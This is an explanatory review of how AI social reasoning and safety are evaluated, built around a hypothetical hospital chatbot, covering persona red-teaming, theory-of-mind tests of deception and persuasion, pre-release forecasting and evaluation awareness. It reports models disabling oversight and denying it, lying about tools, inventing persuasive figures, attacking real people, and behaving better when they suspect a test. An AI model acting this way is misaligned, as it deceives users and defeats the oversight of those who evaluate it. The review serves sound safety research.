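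The most successful remedy used another model to compare the student's current symptoms with the starting ones and write a new instruction, for example to show more distraction. Its 87% figure overstates its success because it leaves out the decline before the first instruction could take effect. Over the whole conversation, symptoms still fell by 7.7 points, compared with 19.9 without the remedy. The instructions also drew on the same 18 items that the judges used for scoring. A model told which items to express more strongly will score higher on them, even if it becomes a less convincing student. Leins and colleagues also found no overall benefit from intervening only after the persona had drifted, compared with intervening on a fixed schedule.

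An evaluator needs to decide which changes in Daniel count as drift. His age and his family shouldn't change during the conversation, but his fear should ease if Nell says something helpful. A monitor that keeps restoring his fear would make it impossible for Nell to succeed. The fixed schedule that Aquilina and colleagues used has this drawback, because their simulated users get worse whatever the chatbot says. One solution is to hold Daniel's profile steady, let his mood respond to Nell, and have a person read a sample of transcripts to check whether each change in mood had a believable cause.

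### Expert attackers and ordinary users

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find harmful behaviour. Automated versions usually rewrite a starting prompt in many ways until one gets a harmful reply. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite the prompt from the viewpoint of a particular person, either an expert attacker or an ordinary user. They tested six models, all now old, from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families.

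Without personas, 15.3% of attacks succeeded. The better of two fixed expert personas raised this to 25.7%. The two fixed ordinary-user personas, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor, did slightly worse than no persona, at 14.3% and 13.3%. When a model invented a suitable persona for each prompt, experts reached 22.3% and ordinary users 16.0%. The prompts from these invented ordinary users were the most varied, but the measure of variety counts repeated words, so we can't tell from it whether the prompts uncovered more kinds of harm.

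Gains on one model may not carry over to others. An earlier version, *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), reported improvements of up to 144%, but only for GPT-4o, which also wrote the attacks and judged the replies.

An expert attacker persona shows how badly a determined person could make Nell behave. The hospital learns more about Daniel's risk from ordinary personas, even though they produce fewer failures, because he isn't trying to break anything. These attacks were also single prompts, so they can't show what happens when someone keeps pressuring Nell for an hour.

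Deng and colleagues also watched 11 professional red-teamers write personas. All but one based a persona on themselves. These personas usually mentioned hobbies and background, while the invented characters tended to have special skills. The red-teamers were more reluctant to push towards harmful content when writing as "I". This is only suggestive with so few people, but asking staff to test Nell "as yourself" might produce gentler tests than asking them to invent a relative.

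Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, studied the effect of instructions on a larger scale. After reviewing 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, they took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for people and rewrote them to name different harms, with three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. A model followed each version to write 100 attacks, which the researchers tried on five targets.

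| Feature of the instructions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Examples of attacks: included / left out | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| Definition of harm: included / left out | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Length: short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Target harm: broad / narrower / exact | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

The experiment shows how instructions written for human red-teamers affect a model that follows them. People might respond differently, and none took part. The evidence on examples and definitions is also weaker than the evidence on the target harm. The researchers changed the target harm on purpose, but whether the instructions had examples or definitions depended on which of the five original sets they came from, and those sets differed in other ways too.

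For physical harm and loss of autonomy, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became more detailed. But for psychological harm, the kind most relevant to Daniel, they succeeded most often (22.7%) with the most detailed instructions.

Despite the lower success rate with definitions, the behaviour still has to be defined before an audit because the judge needs a definition, even if the auditor does better without one. Slater and colleagues' auditors, by contrast, found more reward hacking after reading an abstract that explained it. Since an explanation can help or hinder depending on the auditor, the hospital should pilot the audit of Nell with and without the definition in the auditor's instructions, and publish both versions with the scores.

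## Whether social reasoning scores predict persuasion and deception

Suppose one supplier tells the hospital that its model did badly on false-belief stories and therefore could never manipulate Daniel. A second supplier's model did very well on such stories, and a hospital board member worries that it will manipulate Daniel. The first supplier and the board member are both using a model's answers to questions about beliefs to predict how it will influence people.

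Someone could infer from social reasoning scores that a high-scoring model can deceive, that it is inclined to deceive, or that a low-scoring model is safe. The evidence differs for each inference.

### Why theory of mind should matter

Suppose Nell wanted Daniel to stop ringing the ward. It would have to work out what belief would make him stop, such as that the ward's phone was out of order. Then it would have to recognise that he doesn't believe this yet and find a message that would convince him. Keller and Eisenmann, following Wimmer, describe the victim's false belief as a sub-goal in the deceiver's plan. A model that can't keep track of Daniel's beliefs should therefore be bad at planning to deceive him. *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior*, a review of research on people, goes further, saying that any form of dishonesty requires theory of mind because a liar has to know or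 infer what the other person already knows.

Research on children only partly supports the idea that social reasoning predicts deception. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 children three times, about four months apart. Children's understanding that people have different desires and of who has access to knowledge predicted how their lying developed, but their understanding of false beliefs did not. The standard false-belief task may therefore be a poor predictor of lying even in people.

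The argument also applies only to planned deception. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it will trade and hide the fact, although it has no model of anyone's beliefs. A language model could likewise mislead Daniel by making something up, or by repeating an argument that works on most people.

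### From a low score to safety

Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, argue that safety evaluations should measure theory of mind. They start from reports of models that disabled their own oversight and later denied it, as OpenAI's o1 did in tests by the safety organisation Apollo Research. A developer can train a model not to repeat one such incident, but similar behaviour will appear elsewhere if the incident came from a general process in the model for inferring what others know and want. Aoshima and Akiyama hope that theory-of-mind tests will help distinguish intentional deception from prediction of likely text.

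Aoshima and Akiyama tested 11 open models from 2023 and 2024, none much larger than eight billion parameters, on 218 questions with two options each. Eighty questions were about people who had been deceived. In one, Lisa buys a herbal tea whose maker has concealed that it contains a toxic sedative, and the model predicts whether she will drink it or return it. The score was the probability the model assigned to the right option, so guessing would earn 0.5. Every model averaged below 0.6 on the false-belief questions. They concluded that these models lack the cognitive abilities needed for manipulation or scheming.

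This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The questions cover only the victim's side, because Aoshima and Akiyama found no suitable test of the deceiver's side. The false-belief items came from the behaviour questions in SimpleToM, which were hard even for GPT-4o. The models also had to answer without reasoning first and without the chat format that many of them had learned to use. In all five pairs of models compared, further training after the base stage improved reading comprehension but lowered scores on the questions about victims. That training may have made the models less able to manipulate people, or it may only have made them worse at this unfamiliar format.

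A better test of the inference is to check whether a model that is bad at working out what others believe can still persuade them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025.

### Why telling the whole truth fails

The game, MindGames, has three policy proposals, each of which may raise, lower or leave unchanged three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader has information on all nine effects, while the target has information on only five. The persuader's goal is to get the target to choose a particular proposal. In the first experiment, the target is a simple program that always picks the proposal that best fits its values, given the information it has. It answers questions truthfully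 but provides no information unless asked.

In the researchers' example, the persuader wants proposal A, and the bot, which likes safety, speed and trust, starts out preferring C. It doesn't know that A would speed up development, that C would reduce safety, or that B would increase both speed and trust. If each effect the bot likes counts as 1 and each effect it dislikes as −1, and A starts at 0, the rules of the game determine the other scores:

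| What the bot has heard | A | B | C | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development, and C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Everything, including B's two benefits | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

Revealing one fact is not enough to change the bot's choice, because the bot keeps its earlier choice when two proposals tie. Revealing two well-chosen facts works, but revealing all of them fails because the full set shows that B suits the bot best.

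To choose the right two facts, the persuader needs to know what the bot values and what it already knows. In the "revealed" version of the game, the persuader can see both. In the "hidden" version, the persuader has to ask. Someone who disclosed n facts at random, possibly repeating some, would win with probability

P = (7/9)ⁿ · [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding the two facts that favour B, and the bracket is the chance of then including both useful ones. The product is highest at n = 6, at 7.5%.

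### Persuading a bot and persuading people

In the second experiment, people replaced the bot and earned a bonus for choosing well by the values they were assigned. In the third, people used their own values, which the researchers had estimated with a survey. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
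|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

The human results against the bot come from 124 people who took part in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). In that study, people also outperformed the older model o1-preview at the hidden version.

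Against the bot with hidden beliefs, o3 disclosed an average of 5.3 facts per game and asked 4.7 questions, while people disclosed 2.5 facts and asked 6.1 questions. By the formula above, disclosing five random facts would win about 7% of games, which is close to o3's 6%. Disclosing two or three random facts would win only 2% to 5%, so people were choosing theirs well. In one sample game, o3 opened by praising a proposal for speeding up AI development and raising public trust. It did not ask what the bot valued until its fourth message, and the bot replied that it disliked both outcomes.

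When people played the assigned roles, o3 asked even fewer questions, about 0.4 per game in the hidden version, but persuaded 51% of the people. Its lead over human persuaders there could be due to chance (p = 0.10), but 51% is far above what random disclosure would achieve. The facts o3 disclosed in those conversations would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of the games. Most of its success must therefore have come from something that did not affect the bot.

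Some of the reasons are harmless. People volunteer what they care about, and when two proposals are equally good for them, they may let the other person have their way. Being persuaded generally didn't leave them worse off either. They almost never chose worse than the bot would have, and in 19% of games they chose better.

Other reasons are less harmless. Persuaders in the game are given only the direction of each effect, but in the conversations that Moore and colleagues print, o3 adds details it can't have known. It told one person in the third experiment that a plan's turbines would raise ecosystem health by 20% and that towns would receive a 2% royalty. We can't tell from a few printed conversations how common this was. But if Nell invented figures like these about the risks of an operation, it could mislead Daniel badly without working out anything about his beliefs.

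### Doubts about the experiments

Moore and colleagues excluded more than half of the games in the second experiment. Of 413 games, 47 were unfinished, and in another 182 the target's first choice, made before any conversation, was not the best one for the assigned values. They had good reason to exclude the 182, since those targets may have misunderstood the role or already picked the persuader's proposal. But that left only 184 games, with 35 to 62 in each condition, and the people who understood the task may be easier or harder to persuade than the rest.

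The exclusions don't seem to have created o3's advantage. When the researchers restored the other finished games, its estimated lead in the hidden version shrank somewhat. The larger sample lowered the p-value to 0.048, but the lead wasn't significant after correcting for multiple hypotheses. The exclusions removed 276 of the third experiment's 422 games, and the 94% represents 17 successes in 18 games. With the finished games restored, o3 still beat the human persuaders in both versions, but it no longer did significantly better when it could see the target's survey answers. The rise from 43% to 94% had been the study's best evidence that knowing someone's views makes o3 more persuasive, so that conclusion is uncertain.

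As with EAST and Decrypto, failure at this game has several possible causes. o3 may be poor at planning over many turns or at remembering what it has learned. It may also have a habit of not asking questions, which works well enough with people who say what matters to them but fails with a bot that doesn't. The bot sometimes ignored facts it had been given, because it relied on GPT-4o to sort the persuaders' messages into questions and disclosures. In a check of 74 messages, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 that contained a disclosure. o3 was good at calculating which facts to disclose but bad at getting the information it needed. People, oddly, did no better when they could see the bot's values and knowledge, which suggests that their main difficulty was the calculation.

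Which of these explanations is right doesn't matter for the first supplier's claim, because a model that did no better than chance on a test of planning with other people's beliefs still persuaded about half of the people it talked to. A low score is therefore not evidence of safety. The experiments used unfamiliar policy proposals with little at stake, so they don't show that o3 could talk Daniel into taking his mother out of hospital. They also tested only one model, now several generations old. A newer model might do well on the hidden version, but that wouldn't make a low score any more reassuring.

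Modelling the target may still help a persuader. *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) had a three-billion-parameter model generate likely objections to its claim and trained a separate component to predict how much the target agreed with each one. The resulting persuader was more persuasive than much larger models, including GPT-4o, with a relative gain of 39.4%. The targets were other language models, so the gain might be smaller with people.

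### From a high score to ability

*Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) is an early study of this question. In one task, a burglar asks where the most valuable object in the house is, and the model chooses which room to point to. GPT-4 sent the burglar to the wrong room 98% of the time. When the burglar already expected a trick, so that the truth would mislead him, GPT-4 chose correctly only 12% of the time, or 70% when told to think step by step. Models that did better on simple false-belief questions also tended to deceive better, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.67 on two kinds of task. With only ten models, the true correlations could be anywhere from about zero to 0.9. The older models were weak at both, so general ability could explain the link.

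Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested 28 models in a game where they have to act on what others believe. Two teams watch objects move between containers as players come and go. One player must then name what is in a container, and a right answer earns that player's team a point. Before that player answers, the model can pass, or it can take a half-point penalty to ask someone a question or tell someone something.

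Suppose an opponent saw an apple go into the bag, left the room, and will soon have to say what is in the bag. The model can privately tell her that the bag now holds a brick. If she believes this with probability p, the lie gains the model p − 0.5 points on average, so it is worth telling if she is more likely than not to believe it. If she is already wrong about the bag, lying loses the model half a point, so a good strategic deceiver lies only to opponents who would otherwise be right.

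A model can answer questions about beliefs well and still act on those beliefs poorly. Six models that answered without reasoning named a teammate's false belief correctly 99.7% of the time. But when these six and one other model had to act in the same kind of scenario, they averaged 64.3% at telling a teammate the truth only when the teammate was wrong, and 14.8% at strategic deception. Without reasoning, models tended to give information to whoever was about to answer, even an opponent, so the low deception score wasn't a sign of honesty. Models that could reason before acting did much better in these scenarios, and they lied more often.

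A model can also create a false belief without saying anything false. Slater and colleagues gave models goals such as making one person believe that another is in the kitchen when she isn't. The models had to do this by moving people and objects to control who saw what. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than the human participants. Nell could do the equivalent by posting the new date while Ruth is out of the chat and never pinning it. A monitor that checks Nell's messages for false statements would not detect this.

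Slater and colleagues also turned every task into a set of questions, so their results show how well right answers predict successful action. These are the figures for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief:

| Model | Achieved the goal when it had passed the questions | Achieved the goal when it had failed them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 38% | 31% |
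| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36% | 23% |

Passing the questions was a moderately useful predictor for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but a poor one for GPT-5. One possible reason is that a model can choose a simple plan when it acts, whereas the questions are about a story someone else has set.

A high score is therefore some evidence that a model has a skill it could use to deceive, especially if it can reason before it acts. But the score doesn't show how well the model would carry out a deception, so the second supplier's model needs a test in which it acts. That test should have the model try to create true beliefs as well as false ones, because every model that Slater and colleagues tested was better at creating true beliefs, which gives some protection against deception. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model, than for the others.

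### From a high score to intent

The board member worries about what the model will be inclined to do, and social reasoning scores are almost no help in predicting that. Hagendorff's burglar tasks gave the model a reason to deceive. When he removed the burglar and the reason, GPT-4 pointed an ordinary visitor to the wrong room only 0.4% of the time. The figure rose to 60% when he added a passage to the prompt asking for unethical strategies against rivals, along with a jailbreak to prevent refusals. GPT-4's grasp of false beliefs was presumably the same throughout. Hagendorff says the study can't show how inclined models are to deceive in general.

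Models can become better at understanding others while becoming less inclined to lie. In Ackerman's game, newer models generally understood the other players better, but the latest versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors. Ackerman suggests that training in good character may be responsible. The game's rules also say that players need not tell the truth, so lying there is more like bluffing in poker, and a model that does it well might still be scrupulously honest with Daniel, the patient's son.

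To study a model's inclination to deceive, an evaluator has to change what a lie would achieve and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. Shkolnikov did this with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each played a trading system that had bought shares on an inside tip and had to report to a manager. When the manager had not yet heard about the tip, Gemma's preference for concealing it rose by 33 percentage points and Qwen's by 13. This fits the argument that social reasoning and deception are linked, since what the listener knew affected what the models preferred to say.

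But the effect depended a lot on how the question was worded. For Gemma it was 59 points with one kind of wording and 8 with another. The prompt also supplied the role and the situation. Telling the models outright to leave out the tip raised their preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, much more than giving them a motive to conceal it did. Shkolnikov concludes that none of the experiments shows that a model has a deceptive goal of its own. A deceptive goal that comes from the prompt can still do harm, and a hospital might unknowingly include one in Nell's system prompt.

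### The same skill in tact and cooperation

In Ackerman's game, players use the same skill to judge when a lie would work and when a teammate needs help. Slater and colleagues give the example of an assistant that shows its user the latest flight data so that the user realises a friend's plane will be late. Teachers also need this skill to notice what a pupil has misunderstood. *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that, among 109 children aged three to five, those with a better understanding of false beliefs told more lies to help someone else.

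Nell needs this skill to correct Ruth's mistake about the date while leaving Miriam's white lie about the flowers alone. *AVCORP* (2026) uses theory of mind to identify and resist deception, which would also help Nell if a stranger joined the chat, claimed to be a cousin and asked which ward the mother was on. The hospital therefore shouldn't choose a model for being bad at theory of mind. Such a model would be worse at helping Ruth, and o3's results suggest it could still be very persuasive.

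The hospital can instead test how Nell uses the skill when there is something to gain from misusing it. In one set of chats, Ruth has the wrong date and Nell has its usual instructions. In a matching set, the system prompt adds that the ward is short of staff on Friday and wants as few visitors as possible. If Nell corrects Ruth in the first set but lets her keep the wrong date in the second, it can recognise her mistake, and the added instruction has led it to exploit it.

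## Forecasting harmful behaviour after release

A matched pair of chats can show that Nell doesn't correct Ruth's mistake about the date when the ward would benefit from it, but not how many relatives will come on the wrong day after the hospital starts using a new version of Nell. To estimate that number, the hospital needs a forecast that later records could prove wrong.

### What a forecast has to state

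A forecast can be checked if it specifies a behaviour, a population of conversations and a rate, and the forecaster repeats the same measurement after release. A forecast for Nell might be "In the second and third weeks after release, Nell will confirm a relative's delusion in about 5 of every 100,000 replies, counted using the attached grading instructions." Later records could not contradict "Nell is safe for distressed relatives", because it specifies no behaviour or rate.

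Most tests don't sample from the conversations an agent will have after release. At a hospital, for example, patients' relatives will mostly ask about parking and visiting times. When an auditor invents the conversations instead, the failure rate applies only to those conversations, and a different auditor could get a rate several times higher or lower.

Grading errors matter more as the behaviour gets rarer. Suppose 5 replies in 100,000 confirm a delusion, and the grader catches all of them but also flags one harmless reply in 10,000. It will report about 15 cases, ten of them false. If it makes the same mistakes before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though the predicted and observed rates are both three times too high, so somebody has to read the flagged replies.

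### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method from OpenAI that meets these conditions. Deployment simulation has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep the conversation up to each message and delete everything after it.
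2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each tracked behaviour and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare.

The hospital could take one of last month's chats, cut it off after Daniel's fortieth message, and see how the new model replies. The hospital doesn't need to guess what frightened relatives write, because it already has their messages.

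Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Most of the behaviours have little to do with social reasoning, but two are close to Daniel's case: encouraging harmful dependence on the assistant, and reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. Another, claiming first-hand experience of the physical world, is a lapse from the default persona. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore apply only to that population.

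### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One is to check whether the new model fails more or less often than the old one on hard prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The other is to assume that nothing will change.

When the simulation and the hard prompts both made a prediction and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero, so the prompts gave no predicted direction. Without extremism, the simulation still does better, but its lead narrows to 9 of 10 cases against 7 of 10.

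Nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot, so a hospital would have to start from the predicted changes. In the published figures for these behaviours, the simulation predicted at least a 1.5-fold change in 12 of 27 comparisons and got the direction right in 10 of those 12, which is still a useful record.

The simulation did not beat the assumption of no change overall. To score a forecast p against K cases in N graded replies, the researchers used

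score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where a lower score means that the forecast made the result less surprising. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better than GPT-5.2's old rate on 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average was no better (p = 0.66). The table shows five of the behaviours, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
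|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast that lying about tools would triple was a notable success, since no one could have predicted the increase from the old rate. But for the three behaviours most relevant to Nell, the old rate was a more accurate forecast than the simulation's. For emotional reliance and delusions, the simulation predicted a slight fall, but the real rates rose.

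Chance could explain the forecast's error on delusions. The forecast drew on about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2, so a rate of 3.1 per 100,000 represents only about six cases. Chance can't easily explain the error on emotional reliance, where the simulation found about 21 cases and GPT-5.4's real rate would have produced about 64.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates on a logarithmic scale. But some behaviours are always much more common than others, so even a simple forecast can correlate highly with the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 when the simulation is used as the forecast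 and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are used instead.

The researchers registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set in April, after the release but before looking at the results, so these were not strictly forecasts. The first set did not do significantly better than the hard prompts (p = 0.13), but the April set did, even after the researchers corrected errors in the comparison (p = 0.047). They don't call the corrected result confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

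### The miss on calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is when a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations was about 21 times too low. Chance in sampling does not explain the error, since at the real rate 200,000 conversations would have contained about 70 cases instead of about three.

To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again in the simulation. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the live rate had to come from the simulated environment, which accounted for most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect the software that generated the replies, which differed from the live product's software. They have since replaced it. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4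 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The hospital should therefore replay its chats through Nell's real harness and system prompt. This is harder when the model can act, because a new model that changed live calendar entries during a test might cause the harm the hospital was trying to forecast. In a separate experiment on coding agents, the researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge trying to pick out the real session chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the simulating model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services. For Nell, a copy of the calendar from the day of each chat might serve the same purpose.

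Calculator hacking is also the best evidence for the third step, the search for new misbehaviour. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated search found it in a simulation of that release. However, they ran this test afterwards and on only one fairly common behaviour, so it provides little evidence of how often the search would miss rarer ones.

### How many conversations a test needs

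If a behaviour occurs in a share p of replies, the chance that n independent replies contain no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 35.2 per 100,000, a test of 1,000 conversations with one graded reply each finds nothing with probability

(1 − 0.000352)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

A supplier could run that test on a model that behaves this way thousands of times a day and truthfully report no cases. The table shows the probability of seeing no cases at two of GPT-5.4's actual rates.

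| Replies tested | Calculator hacking (35.2 per 100,000) | Reinforcing delusions (5.2 per 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 59% |
| 100,000 | Almost zero | 0.6% |

Comparing two models takes far more replies than finding one case. If one model's rate is 35.2 per 100,000 and another's is half that, an evaluator needs about 130,000 replies from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

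Some harms are too rare even for that. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for having done so. Suppose 2% of Nell's chats involve a relative in acute distress. The hospital tests 5,000 replies from those chats and 5,000 from the rest, and finds ten failures in the first group and one in the second. The estimated overall rate is

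0.02 × (10 / 5,000) + 0.98 × (1 / 5,000) ≈ 0.00024

or 24 per 100,000. Simply dividing 11 failures by 10,000 replies would give 110. Adversarial selection doesn't allow this correction, because nobody knows what share of real chats the selected items represent. The estimate is still rough, since most of it comes from the single failure in the second group.

A rate per reply can also hide how often one person meets the behaviour. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance in 32.1 of every 100,000 replies. Someone who received 40 replies a night for 30 nights would receive 1,200, and if cases fell at random, the chance of at least one would be

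1 − (1 − 0.000321)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.32

In practice, the cases probably cluster among people who are already lonely or dependent, so they would affect fewer users, but some of those users many times. The hospital should forecast the share of relatives affected as well as the share of replies.

Few hospitals have 100,000 old chats, and outside evaluators usually have no real conversations because, as OpenAI notes, labs usually can't share private data. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to have published. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using the WildChat forecasts to pick the better of two models gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Forecasts this accurate can reveal a large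 problem in a general chatbot. Hospital chats have different users and purposes from those in WildChat, so even a few thousand of the hospital's own chats might be more informative about Nell.

### Harms that build over many turns

Deployment simulation tests one new reply per conversation. The earlier conversation may be long, but the old model wrote the assistant's side of it. If the old Nell kept Daniel at a polite distance, the new Nell replies to that conversation, even if it would have spent the previous hour drawing him closer.

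A new model could therefore cause more harm even if it answers each message as well as the old one did. Suppose that 1% of users' messages show dependence on the assistant, and that both models encourage it in 0.2% of their replies to such messages. The simulation will predict 2 cases per 100,000 replies. If the new model's warmth raises the share of dependent messages to 3%, the real rate will be 6 per 100,000.

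Williams and colleagues reply that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. They give no details of those experiments. Many of the behaviours they track, such as lying about tools, can happen in a single reply, so an average over 20 behaviours could hide an improvement on the two or three that develop slowly. OpenAI itself says that simulating more turns may be important for making the method more realistic.

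Their error analysis provides better evidence for their position. They had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations in which GPT-5.2 had written the assistant's earlier turns, and to conversations in which GPT-5.4 had written them. The rates of each behaviour differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. That difference includes any effect of GPT-5.4's earlier replies on the conversation and any change in what people were asking about. For two models this similar, the effect of earlier turns within a conversation seems moderate. The gap could be larger if the hospital replaced a terse assistant with a warm one. The comparison also doesn't cover how months of use affect a person.

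We would expect the large forecasting error on emotional reliance if GPT-5.4 had led users into more dependent conversations, but an unrealistic environment could also have caused it. To test which explanation applies to Nell, the hospital could have a simulated Daniel continue a real chat for ten more turns with each model, then compare the last replies. This is somewhat less realistic, because a model writes Daniel's messages in those turns.

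### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it may be in a test. It can make a forecast less reliable because the model may behave differently when it thinks that no real person is affected or that someone is checking.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests. It classified at least 98.9% of conversations from ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It seems to have recognised the evaluations by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. The model's reasoning referred to how others would check or grade its work in 62% to 76% of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and in 0.12% of real conversations. Replaying real chats largely removes these clues, which may be the method's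 greatest advantage over inventing scenarios.

Newer models much more often consider whether they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings.

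That figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases. It may have considered the idea and rejected it, or accepted it and carried on as usual. If a is the share of test conversations in which the model acts on a suspicion, r₁ its rate of harmful replies in those conversations and r₀ its rate in the others, then

test rate = a · r₁ + (1 − a) · r₀

In the worst case, the model's suspicion keeps it from misbehaving in all of the 96%. A test rate of 1% would then mean that it misbehaves 25% of the time when it is not suspicious. If suspicion makes no difference to its behaviour, the test rate is accurate. An evaluator can't tell from the 96% alone which of these is closer to the truth.

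*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for a model behaving the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's reviewers examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and linked awareness of a test to a substantive choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made, or by how much.

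peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, changed the belief directly. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs on one task designed to tempt it. With one added line, which stated that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, it did so in 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line changed the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it involved one task with no people in it. But it suggests that a test which announces itself could understate this model's misbehaviour nearly fivefold.

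Suspecting a simulation can also make a model's behaviour worse. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If Nell tells a simulated Daniel that the ward is hiding something, the hospital shouldn't excuse it on the grounds that Nell thought Daniel was invented, because Nell might think the same of the real Daniel.

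### What this does to social tests

Social tests are easy to recognise, especially those built on the Sally-Anne plot. This matters less for measuring what a model can do than for forecasting what it will do, because a model that suspects a test must still work out what a character believes. It could, however, hide an ability by answering wrongly on purpose.

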